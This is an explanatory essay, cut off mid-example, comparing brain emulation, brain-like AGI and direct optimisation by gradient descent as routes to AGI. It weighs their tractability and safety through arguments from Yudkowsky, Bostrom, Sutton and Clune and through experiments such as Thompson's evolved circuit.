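# Copying the brain or optimising directly for intelligence: which route to AGI is more tractable and safer

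## The routes and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual work that people can. There are two broad approaches to building it. Brain-based approaches model the machine on the human brain, either by recovering the principles by which the brain learns or by reproducing a brain in software. Direct optimisation sets a measurable objective and uses an automatic search to find a system that scores well on it, whether or not the result resembles anything in biology. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from direct optimisation. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 2000s over which approach is more likely to work and which would be safer, and much of their vocabulary predates today's systems.

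*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual reason for looking to the brain. The space of possible designs is vast, few of them are likely to be intelligent, and the human brain is the only proof that any are. The paper, whose four authors were all then at the AI company DeepMind, recommends something much looser than a copy. The phrase "copying the brain" covers at least three different projects.

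### Three levels of copying

The most literal way to copy the brain is whole brain emulation, which simulates one particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that later reports still start from, describes imaging a brain finely enough to see its cells and their connections, then turning the images into a program. The imaging yields a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, which researchers already have for small animals such as the fruit fly. The programmers also need the brain's plasticity rules, which govern how connections change with experience. Without them, the copy could not form new memories.

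Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a brain from merely simulating it. Suppose the brain has a state x(t), which changes from moment to moment under an input I by a rule f, and which produces an output O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A program with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model would reproduce the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it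 had none.

The definition is too demanding if taken strictly, because chaotic systems diverge after even a tiny initial difference, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Researchers have not settled how detailed the model must be. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants guessed that the required level of detail lies somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside the neurons. A working model of only some brain regions or mechanisms is called a partial brain emulation.

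Brain-like AGI would use the brain's learning and decision principles without copying a particular brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on this scenario, defines it in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* as AI code with algorithmic ingredients similar to the brain's, which can do the intelligent things people do "for the same underlying reasons". He expects its builders to leave out whatever they can. Some people born without a cerebellum hold jobs and live independently, so the cerebellum is probably dispensable. Byrnes also counts an algorithm as brain-like if its inventors arrived at the same method as the brain without studying it. A narrower definition, in which the principles come from neuroscience, is more useful for comparing research routes. Nick Bostrom calls this kind of system "neuromorphic AI", but engineers also use "neuromorphic" for computing hardware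 that mimics neural circuits.

The loosest form of copying takes a single idea from the brain and uses it in a system that otherwise draws little on biology. Hassabis and colleagues give an example from their own company, the deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games. It stored past moments of play and trained on them again later. Its designers took this technique, called experience replay, from theories of how the hippocampus and the neocortex work together in memory. The artificial neuron is also loosely borrowed from biology. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls such units "caricatures" of biological neurons. A network with borrowed parts still belongs to direct optimisation if those parts are kept or removed according to the network's score on an objective.

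### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) offers a way to classify these projects. Marr argued that a full account of an information-processing system explains what it computes and why (the computational level), what representations and procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and what physical hardware it runs on (the implementational level). In sorting, for example, the goal is an ordered list, quicksort and bubble sort are two algorithms that achieve it, and either can be carried out by a laptop or by a person with index cards. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, not of organisation, so they do not correspond to brain regions, cells and molecules.

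Whole brain emulation works at the level of hardware, copying the brain's cells and their interactions. If the copy is good enough, it also reproduces the brain's algorithm and goal, even if nobody can state either. Brain-like AGI works at the level of the algorithm. Hassabis and colleagues borrow from the brain at the computational and algorithmic levels and treat the physical mechanism as less relevant. They contrast this with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to reproduce neural circuits in detail.

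All this assumes that people can separate an algorithm from its hardware. Marr thought they could, since he took the levels to be only loosely coupled. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, objects that the separation suits digital computers far better than brains, where the pattern of connections may itself be the computation. He adds that neuroscientists discovered grid cells, which help an animal track its position, by looking at data, and that no analysis of the task had predicted them. Byrnes, by contrast, suggests that a brain's algorithm should run on silicon using different low-level operations, just as a C program compiles to many different processors. Both can be right, because silicon can probably run the algorithm once somebody knows it, but finding it may take long study of brain tissue. If it does, brain-like AGI depends on detailed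 neuroscience more than its place at the algorithmic level suggests.

### Direct optimisation, step by step

Direct optimisation requires no theory of the brain, and its users do not need to know an algorithm for the task. The usual method is gradient descent.

1. People choose an objective, normally a number called the loss that measures how badly the system is doing. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.
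2. They choose a parameterised network, which is a fixed pattern of calculations containing adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. These usually start at random values.
3. A program runs the network on some examples and calculates the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
4. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
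5. It repeats the last two steps on further examples until the loss stops falling or the computing budget runs out.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size, the update is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Take a network with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w, and a single training example with input 2 and correct output 6. The right weight is 3, though nobody has to know that in advance. If the loss is the squared error, L(w) = (2w − 6)², its slope is 8w − 24. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.05, the first updates are these:

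| Updates made | Weight w | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.800 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.280 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.568 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each update removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten updates the weight is about 2.99. If the step size is above 0.25, each update overshoots 3 by more than the previous error, so the weight moves further from 3 each time.

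A large model has billions of weights or more, and its gradient contains one slope for each. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently by working backwards through the network from the error. Paul Werbos devised it, and Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made it influential in a 1986 paper. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea did not come directly from neuroscience.

In Marr's terms, people write down something close to the goal and the search supplies the algorithm. Marr's levels fit only loosely, as Pillow says of deep learning generally, because a low loss on the training examples does not determine what the network computes. Anyone can see that a network with a single weight of 3 has learned to triple its input, but nobody can read a billion weights that way.

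### Two meanings of building intelligence directly

Building intelligence directly, without copying the brain, can mean two things. In designed AI, people choose the parts and can explain why each one works. The programmers of a route planner, for example, wrote its search procedure and can prove that it returns the shortest path. In trained AI, people choose the objective, the data and the outline of the network, and training then searches for the weights. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2022), describes this as a change in what counts as source code, because programmers now mostly assemble a dataset and a rough network outline instead of writing the instructions themselves.

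Older terms often don't distinguish designed AI from trained AI. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2018) lists whole brain emulation and neuromorphic AGI alongside "de novo" AGI, which means AGI built from the ground up. That description fits designed and trained AI equally well.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom treated mathematical, top-down AI, neuromorphic AI and brute-force search as separate routes. He preferred the mathematical approach to neuromorphic AI because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were doing. Ideally, they could prove theorems about how the system would behave. He thought brute-force search, such as with genetic algorithms, was undesirable because, like neuromorphic AI, it could succeed while its builders only partly understood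 the result. Gradient descent is a different kind of search from a genetic algorithm and far more efficient for large networks, but the same objection applies to it.

In the 2000s, people who argued against copying brains compared brains with designed AI and took understanding as their standard. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that the greatest danger of AI was people deciding too early that they understood it. The leading systems of 2026 are trained, and their makers do not understand them in the sense that argument required. In the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question of whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs with a flat "No", which is slightly too strong. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, points out that people know a good deal about language models,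 starting with what their developers train them to do. Developers can also inspect every weight, but they mostly lack an account of the procedure that the weights carry out. The argument for preferring designed AI to brains therefore does not yet support preferring trained AI.

Like today's systems, brain-like AGI would get most of its knowledge from training. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithms, in code loosely comparable to the genome, and those algorithms to build a model from experience, perhaps with trillions of adjustable parameters. The two routes differ in where the learning algorithm and the architecture come from.

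### Tractable and safe

A route to AGI is tractable if people can complete it with the knowledge, data, computing and time available. Sandberg and Bostrom use the word more narrowly, for instance when they ask whether a practical computer could run the simulation, but a route can fail if any of the four is lacking. Emulation lacks data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single cells and single spikes, and they estimate that detailed images of one human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI lacks knowledge, because nobody has the right algorithms, whereas enough chips are probably affordable already, or will be within a decade, even for small companies. Direct optimisation requires less knowledge of how intelligence works but more data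 and computing.

Progress is also easier to measure on some routes than on others, though a clear milestone can still be a long way off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes emulation's milestones, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, as clearer than machine learning's ambiguous capability benchmarks.

A system is safe if people can predict its behaviour and its motives are acceptable. A system can meet one condition without the other. An emulation of a kind person might mean well and still behave unexpectedly, while a simple program with a harmful goal may be perfectly predictable. Bostrom's case against neuromorphic AGI, as Eth summarises it, concerns both conditions. Such a system would be messier than de novo AGI, and so harder to align with its builders' chosen values, and it would lack safeguards such as compassion, which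 an emulation would carry over from the human brain. The objection about messiness is strongest if the de novo AGI is designed rather than trained, because it is much less obvious that a neuromorphic system would be messier than a trained network with billions of weights.

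## The argument that evolution did not build brains to be understood

Bostrom's objection that brain-based designs would be messy draws on an older argument about the brain's origin. Evolution kept whatever helped animals survive and reproduce, whether or not anyone could understand how it worked. Untangling the brain's methods may therefore take more effort than inventing new ones. Yudkowsky, who co-founded an early research institute on AI risk, argued along these lines in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and in essays from the same year. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the same institute, added related points in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012).

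### The steps of the argument

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection preserves changes that help an animal to reproduce. A design that is easy to understand has no advantage over an equally effective one that is not.
2. Brain parts therefore often serve several functions at once and depend on one another in ways that engineers would avoid.
3. Many of the brain's features are responses to biological limits that computers do not share, such as slow neurons and a small energy supply.
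4. Anyone who wants to copy only the features that matter for intelligence must first tell them apart from the rest, which requires a detailed understanding of the brain.
5. So extracting the useful part of the brain may cost more than designing an intelligent machine afresh.

Yudkowsky supports the contrast with engineering by citing a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice, which implies that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program computes, or even whether it multiplies two numbers. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer needs to design one bridge that will carry a 30-ton lorry, not predict whether any given heap of steel would. Rice's theorem rules out a single method for analysing all programs, but it does not rule out analysing one particular system such as the brain. It does explain why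 people usually get a machine they can understand only by setting out to build one.

A machine can be legible in this sense even if nobody can predict everything it will do. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone inspecting the program could not tell that it would win, but might see that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones.

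Evolution also cannot scrap a design and start again. If an organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently, only one animal in 1,024 will have the complete set. Yudkowsky concludes that complex machinery must spread through a species piece by piece, with each new part useful alongside parts that nearly every member already has. Later parts depend on earlier ones, which can hardly change without breaking something. A mutation in one of the genes that lay out the body can produce a fruit fly embryo that develops normally except that it has no head. In *Failure by Analogy*, one of the 2008 essays, he suggests that neurons may be a poor building material that evolution could not replace.

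Existing parts often acquire second uses. Dopamine, for example, helps control movement and also carries signals about reward. Some patients who take dopamine-like drugs for Parkinson's disease become compulsive gamblers. A researcher who wants to copy only the reward signal has to separate it from dopamine's other functions.

Muehlhauser and Salamon list several limits on the brain that a computer would not share. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less. Because neurons fire slowly, the brain cannot quickly perform any computation that needs more than about 100 steps in sequence, so it relies on doing many things in parallel. Skull size and metabolism restrict the number of neurons, and long connections take up space and energy. An arrangement of cells might be essential to thought or might only save wiring, and we cannot tell which from the anatomy alone.

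Human engineers can also make systems that are hard to understand. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an early version of part of Muehlhauser and Salamon's work, contrasts designed AI, which it calls transparent, with opaque AI. Like the brain, an opaque AI could be "a messy ensemble of cognitive modules". Different teams might have written these modules for different purposes. The argument therefore applies to any process that accumulates working parts whether or not people can understand them, and evolution is the clearest case.

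The argument's conclusion compares the difficulty of extracting the brain's methods with the difficulty of designing a mind from nothing, but its premises only give reasons to expect the first to be hard. They include no estimate of how hard the second would be, and nobody in 2008 had done it.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

Engineers can run a process like natural selection on hardware and then examine the result. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, let a genetic algorithm design a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. The algorithm controlled a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, where 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours.

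The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at one steady voltage for the first and another for the second. Thompson supplied no clock or external timing components, which made the task hard because a cell responds within billionths of a second, while the tones' cycles last roughly 100,000 times longer.

The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit five bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. Strings with higher scores had a better chance of producing offspring, which combined bits from two parents, with a few random changes. Each test took five seconds, so the whole run lasted two to three weeks. After about 3,500 generations the circuit did the task well.

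Thompson fixed cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Most of the hundred cells were unnecessary, but a handful affected performance although no chain of connections led from them to the output. In one case, fixing a cell severely damaged the circuit even though no other cell used its result. These cells probably acted through a physical side effect, such as the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A copy of only the connected parts of the wiring diagram would have left them out. The circuit also depended on its particular patch of silicon. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to recover fully.

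This is good evidence that a search which rewards only performance will exploit effects that no engineer would have considered. Gradient descent also keeps whatever improves the score, so the lesson may apply to trained networks as much as to brains. Thompson's experiment is weaker evidence about brains, because he tested every candidate on one chip in one laboratory, whereas a brain design has to work in every member of a species, whose cells all differ slightly. Selection tends to eliminate designs that rely on the peculiarities of one piece of tissue. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures to make them more robust.

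In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much of how the circuit worked. Still, an engineer using a clock could have designed a tone detector far more quickly than anyone could have reverse-engineered this one. Designing from scratch was easier here only because engineers already understood tones and timers, and they had no comparable theory of intelligence.

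### Neuroscience methods on a known machine

The brain may be hard to understand because of how it evolved, or because neuroscientists have weak methods. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, returns to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. Lazebnik's biologist would get a hundred radios, cut one transistor out of each, and report that the radios without it make a statistically significant buzzing noise.

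Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I computer and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuit, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record each one while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. No neuroscientist has data this complete for any brain. The pair then applied several standard neuroscience methods.

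| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time, like a brain lesion | About 1,560 removals stopped all three games and about as many had no effect; some of the others stopped only one game | No transistor is dedicated to a game; each contributes to simple operations that many programs use |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors appeared to be tuned to brightness | Their actual function had no direct connection with brightness |
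| Averaging activity over regions, as some brain electrodes do | Rhythms resembling those in brain recordings | What the regions compute |
| Reducing all the recordings to a few shared patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read and write signals | How those signals fit into the processing of an instruction |

The methods found real regularities in the data, but none revealed the chip's basic organisation, in which registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit combines them and a control circuit decodes each instruction. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone might not produce understanding of the brain, and that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems where they can check the answer.

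A small team designed the 6502, and engineers understand it at every level, so the experiment provides no evidence that evolved systems are harder to understand than designed ones. It still supports the argument, because if these methods fail on a machine that people built to be understood, there is little reason to expect them to succeed on a brain, which evolution did not build for that purpose.

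That inference is questionable because a microprocessor may be a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are slower than transistors, but work in far greater parallel and have many more inputs. The chip is also a general-purpose machine. The difference between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* lies in the program in memory, so we shouldn't expect to find it in the transistors. In brains, the same tissue stores and processes information, and many regions are specialised. Damage to the primary visual cortex causes blindness, which helps explain what that region does. Brains also have considerable redundancy, so removing one neuron rarely has the drastic effect of removing one transistor.

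Neuroscientists have also had successes, particularly in the retina, where they can explain what many circuits compute. The microprocessor study is best read as evidence that a complete recording, a complete map and standard statistics are not enough without a hypothesis about what the system is doing. It does not show how well a neuroscientist would do with good hypotheses and experiments designed to test them.

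### Birds and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky ends his chapter with the best-known comparison in this debate, predicting that it will be easier to build a Boeing 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or attach jet engines to one. He was answering people who would prefer to scan human brains into computers and upgrade them before anyone built AI. He argued that an upgrade would require excellent knowledge of the brain's high-level functions and would push the brain outside the narrow conditions in which its parts evolved to work, perhaps driving the person insane. These objections are much weaker against copying a brain without upgrading it.

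*Failure by Analogy* uses flight to make a different point, which is that the builders of a proposed AI should be able to explain why it would be intelligent without pointing to the brain. Inventors built machines with flapping wings because birds flap and fly, but the machines stayed on the ground. The Wright brothers could explain why their aeroplane would fly without mentioning birds, because its wings would push air downwards and generate lift. By Yudkowsky's standard, a likeness to the brain can suggest ideas for an AI but doesn't prove that it will be intelligent.

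The Wrights did look at birds, as he acknowledges, and the history is less one-sided than the slogan about the 747. They began with lift tables from the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, who had studied storks and measured the lift of curved surfaces shaped like birds' wings. Their early gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from the tables, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. For sideways balance, they twisted the glider's wings so that one side rose and the other fell. Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900 that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. In a 1941 letter, Orville played down the influence of birds, saying he could not think of anything the brothers had first learned from them. He said they had worked out principles and then watched to see whether birds used them.

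By either brother's account, birds were useful for understanding the principles of flight. The Wrights did not copy feathers or flapping, and they chose the shape of the wing by measurement. Later aircraft designers replaced wing-twisting with hinged flaps, which do the same job by a simpler mechanism. This history is much closer to brain-like AGI, which would keep the brain's learning principles and discard its biology, than to ignoring the brain. The flight comparison is therefore a good argument against copying a bird in detail but a poor one against studying birds.

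Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* also argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, inefficient one would be good enough for people. A bird would look just as intricate even if powered flight didn't require it. Similarly, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AGI must be complex. This supports trying to build AGI without copying the brain, but also the hope that a simple learning method underlies the brain's biological detail.

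The comparison with flight can also make intelligence look easier than it is. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that there are many ways to achieve it, whereas human-like intelligence appeared in only one lineage. Aeroplanes outdo birds in speed and load, but they cannot land on a branch, repair their own wings or feed themselves. This hardly matters for transport, but a machine that beat people on only a few measures would not be AGI. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a non-biological route can match the full range of human abilities. Some neuroscientists do expect AI to differ from the brain much as an aeroplane differs from a bird. Thomas Naselaris of the University of Minnesota told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers were "discovering new routes to intelligence" and were not re-creating human biology.

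### When evolution produces modules

If evolution always produced a tangle, researchers would have to understand the whole brain to understand any part of it. Simulations suggest that it sometimes produces modules instead, meaning groups of parts with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. One common measure of this is

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules, L is the number of connections in the network, l is the number inside a given module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to that module's parts. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the module by chance. Take two groups with four internal connections each and a single connection between them. Then L is 9, l is 4 and d is 9 for each group, which gives Q = 2 × (4/9 − 1/4), or about 0.39. A network with no more internal connections than chance would produce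 has a Q of 0.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs. In one task, the circuit had to detect whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on and exactly one of the last two was on. When this goal stayed the same, evolution produced working circuits that were not modular. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon switched the link between the two conditions from "and" to "or" or back every 20 generations. Those circuits developed a separate module for each pair of inputs and needed only a few generations to adapt after a switch. Switching between goals that shared no sub-problems did not have the same effect.

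In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that selecting for less wiring can make networks more modular even when the goal stays the same. They evolved small networks to judge whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right of an eight-pixel artificial retina. When selection depended on performance alone, the modularity score, Q, was typically about 0.18. When it also favoured networks with less wiring, Q rose to about 0.42, and the networks performed better and adapted faster to new tasks.

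Both conditions apply to real brains. Animals face changing problems that share parts, such as recognising an object and then deciding whether to eat it or run from it, and neural wiring uses energy and space. In the original argument, wiring length is one of the biological limits that obscure how the brain thinks. Given the result about wiring, though, the same limit may have made the brain easier to analyse part by part.

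We don't know how much easier modules make the brain to understand. The simulated networks were tiny, and the researchers had chosen tasks that divide neatly in two, so they knew which modules to look for. Neuroscientists have to discover both the modules and the tasks. A module can also be tangled inside. Yudkowsky assumes that the brain has modules, and the draft describes it as a messy ensemble of them, so the disagreement is about whether a researcher can understand one module without understanding most of the others.

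### Two ways round full understanding

These objections reduce the likely difficulty of understanding the whole brain. It would still be hard, but probably not impossible. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence is intelligible in principle, partly because scientists have often explained things that earlier generations declared inexplicable.

The claim that a fresh design would take less work has held up less well. In a LessWrong discussion of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, one reader objected that people can build things they do not understand, and routinely do so in machine learning. An older example is the Montgolfier brothers, who flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke, not heat, made it rise. Today's trained networks are a much stronger example. Ganguli (2026) writes in *Toward a Science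 of Intelligence* that "we barely have any scientific understanding" of their capabilities or weaknesses. If builders of trained AI can succeed without a full explanation, builders who start from the brain may be able to as well.

Researchers could copy only the brain's learning principles. Much of an adult brain's complexity comes from experience, and the human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so the learning machinery may be far simpler than the structure it produces. Researchers would still have to find that machinery among the biological detail, but they would not need to explain most of what the brain has learned.

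The other way is to copy the brain so closely that nobody needs to know which parts matter. A reader of *Failure by Analogy* pointed out that a sufficiently exact simulation of a bird would fly in a simulated world, whether or not the programmer understood lift. Another commenter doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful biological function by matching individual neurons without understanding what the circuit did. There is still no complete working copy of even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. To copy Thompson's circuit, for example, someone would need to know that the wiring diagram was not enough and which other physical effects to measure, though not why the unconnected cells mattered.

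## The case for optimising directly

The older argument against copying brains was for machines that people design and understand. The case for training a machine is instead that methods using more computing have repeatedly overtaken those that depend on human insight, and that evolution, a search without intelligence, produced human minds.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing are the most effective in the long run, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing can improve a program only by building in what they know about the task, and this helps at first. But much more computing becomes available soon after a typical project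 ends, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that stop it from using the extra computing.

Sutton gives four examples. Most computer-chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Those researchers objected that people do not play chess that way. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with self-play (learning by playing against themselves). In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning has since relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers stopped programming systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and let networks learn what to look for.

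Not all of Sutton's examples support training. Deep Blue, his chess example, learned very little; people designed it and ran it with a great deal of computing power. It shows that a machine need not play like a person, but not whether people should write the machine or train it.

The lesson is also a weaker argument against brain-like AGI than it first appears. Sutton objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, because they are endlessly complex. He wants people to build in only the methods that can discover them. A learning algorithm reverse-engineered from the brain would be such a method, and running it on ever more chips would follow his advice. The lesson does count against keeping any feature of the brain that prevents a system from using more computing power.

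### Searching for the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environment

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed automating much more of the work. He thought most machine-learning researchers were following a "manual" path, in which they invent building blocks of intelligence one at a time and somebody eventually combines them. His partial list of blocks runs to several dozen. Combining them would be very hard, since a block that works well alongside some others may fail alongside the rest, and he compared the likely effort to the Apollo programme. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that learns three things which people usually supply:

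- The architecture, meaning how the network's parts connect. By 2019, automatic searches had already found architectures that beat human designs on two heavily studied image-recognition benchmarks.
- The learning algorithm. An outer search trains a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In one version the weights stay fixed during each task, and the network learns through its changing internal activity.
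- The environments and training data, including the order in which the learner meets them. Clune considered this the hardest part and the least studied. A program that plays football against itself will never learn to write poetry, because its world contains none.

Clune's historical evidence resembles Sutton's. Vision researchers first wrote whole programs by hand, then combined hand-made feature detectors with learning, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. Clune expected the tools of machine learning to be learned eventually too, instead of designed by hand. He also argued that a search starting from almost nothing is the only approach we know can produce general intelligence, because evolution did it.

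He did not think anyone could simply score candidates on intelligence and select the best. Such a score would give no guidance for most of the search. Nobody could breed intelligent life from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, since every bacterium would get the same result. A score can also mislead. Engineers who rewarded faster ways of heating food would probably not have invented the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

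These are serious problems for direct optimisation in general, but training a network to predict text largely avoids one of them, the lack of guidance. Every word in the training data gives a measure of how wrong the network's prediction was, even when its weights are random. The network can lower its loss first by learning which words are common, and later by learning grammar, facts and some reasoning.

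The systems of 2026 lie between Clune's two paths. People still choose the outline of the network, the method of updating its weights and much of the data, but they increasingly treat these choices as something to optimise. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a language model, describes model development as a "system-level optimization problem" and the solution as a "hill-climbing machine". Clune expected that the automatic path would probably produce a machine whose workings we do not understand, and he gave this as a reason to continue with the manual path even if the automatic one succeeded first.

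### Evolution and gradient descent compared

Evolution and gradient descent both keep changes that improve a score, but neither score measures intelligence directly. Evolution favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, and intelligence helps only when its benefits outweigh drawbacks such as a longer childhood and a brain that needs more energy. Gradient descent on a language model favours weights that give a higher probability to the next word. The people running gradient descent can at least change the objective when it produces something they do not want.

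Evolution and gradient descent also store their results in different places. Evolution changes the genome, which in humans has about 3 billion letters of at most two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. What an animal learns during its life does not enter its genes, so its offspring must learn it again. Gradient descent changes the network's weights, so each step builds on what the network has already learned, and a single training run does work that biology divides between evolution and childhood.

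Gradient descent gets much more guidance from each step than evolution gets from each generation. If organisms reproduce asexually and one offspring in k survives to breed, selection supplies at most log₂ k bits of information per generation, which is one bit if half survive and ten if one in 1,024 does. Sexual reproduction raises the limit, because offspring can combine useful mutations from two parents. A gradient step on a network with a billion weights provides a billion slopes, one for each weight. Finding them by nudging each weight separately would take a billion extra runs of the network, whereas backpropagation finds them all with about as much computation as a few runs.

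The billion slopes contain far less useful information than their number suggests. They are noisy because each step uses only some of the data, and they describe only the effect of small changes. Gradient descent also needs a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, and it normally doesn't change the architecture. Evolution doesn't need smoothness and can change the whole body plan, though slowly.

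### What evolution implies about the difficulty of AI

Before trained networks could do much, the evolution of humans was some of the best evidence that a search process could find intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined two versions of this argument. The first is that the problem cannot be extremely hard for engineers if a blind process solved it. The second is that engineers will eventually be able to rerun evolution on fast computers.

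Shulman and Bostrom estimated what a rerun would cost. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons, and the pair multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals. Nervous systems have existed for a little under a billion years, so a computer that had to finish within one year would need to run about 10⁹ times faster than life. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, which gives

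10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

With other levels of detail in the neuron model, the estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and by the same calculations, even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of its selection has little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. No computer in 2026 comes close to 10³¹ operations per second, so the search that produced today's trained networks must have used far less computation than evolution's.

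Both versions of the argument assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve, and our own existence may be no evidence of this. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on nearly every planet. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

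How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

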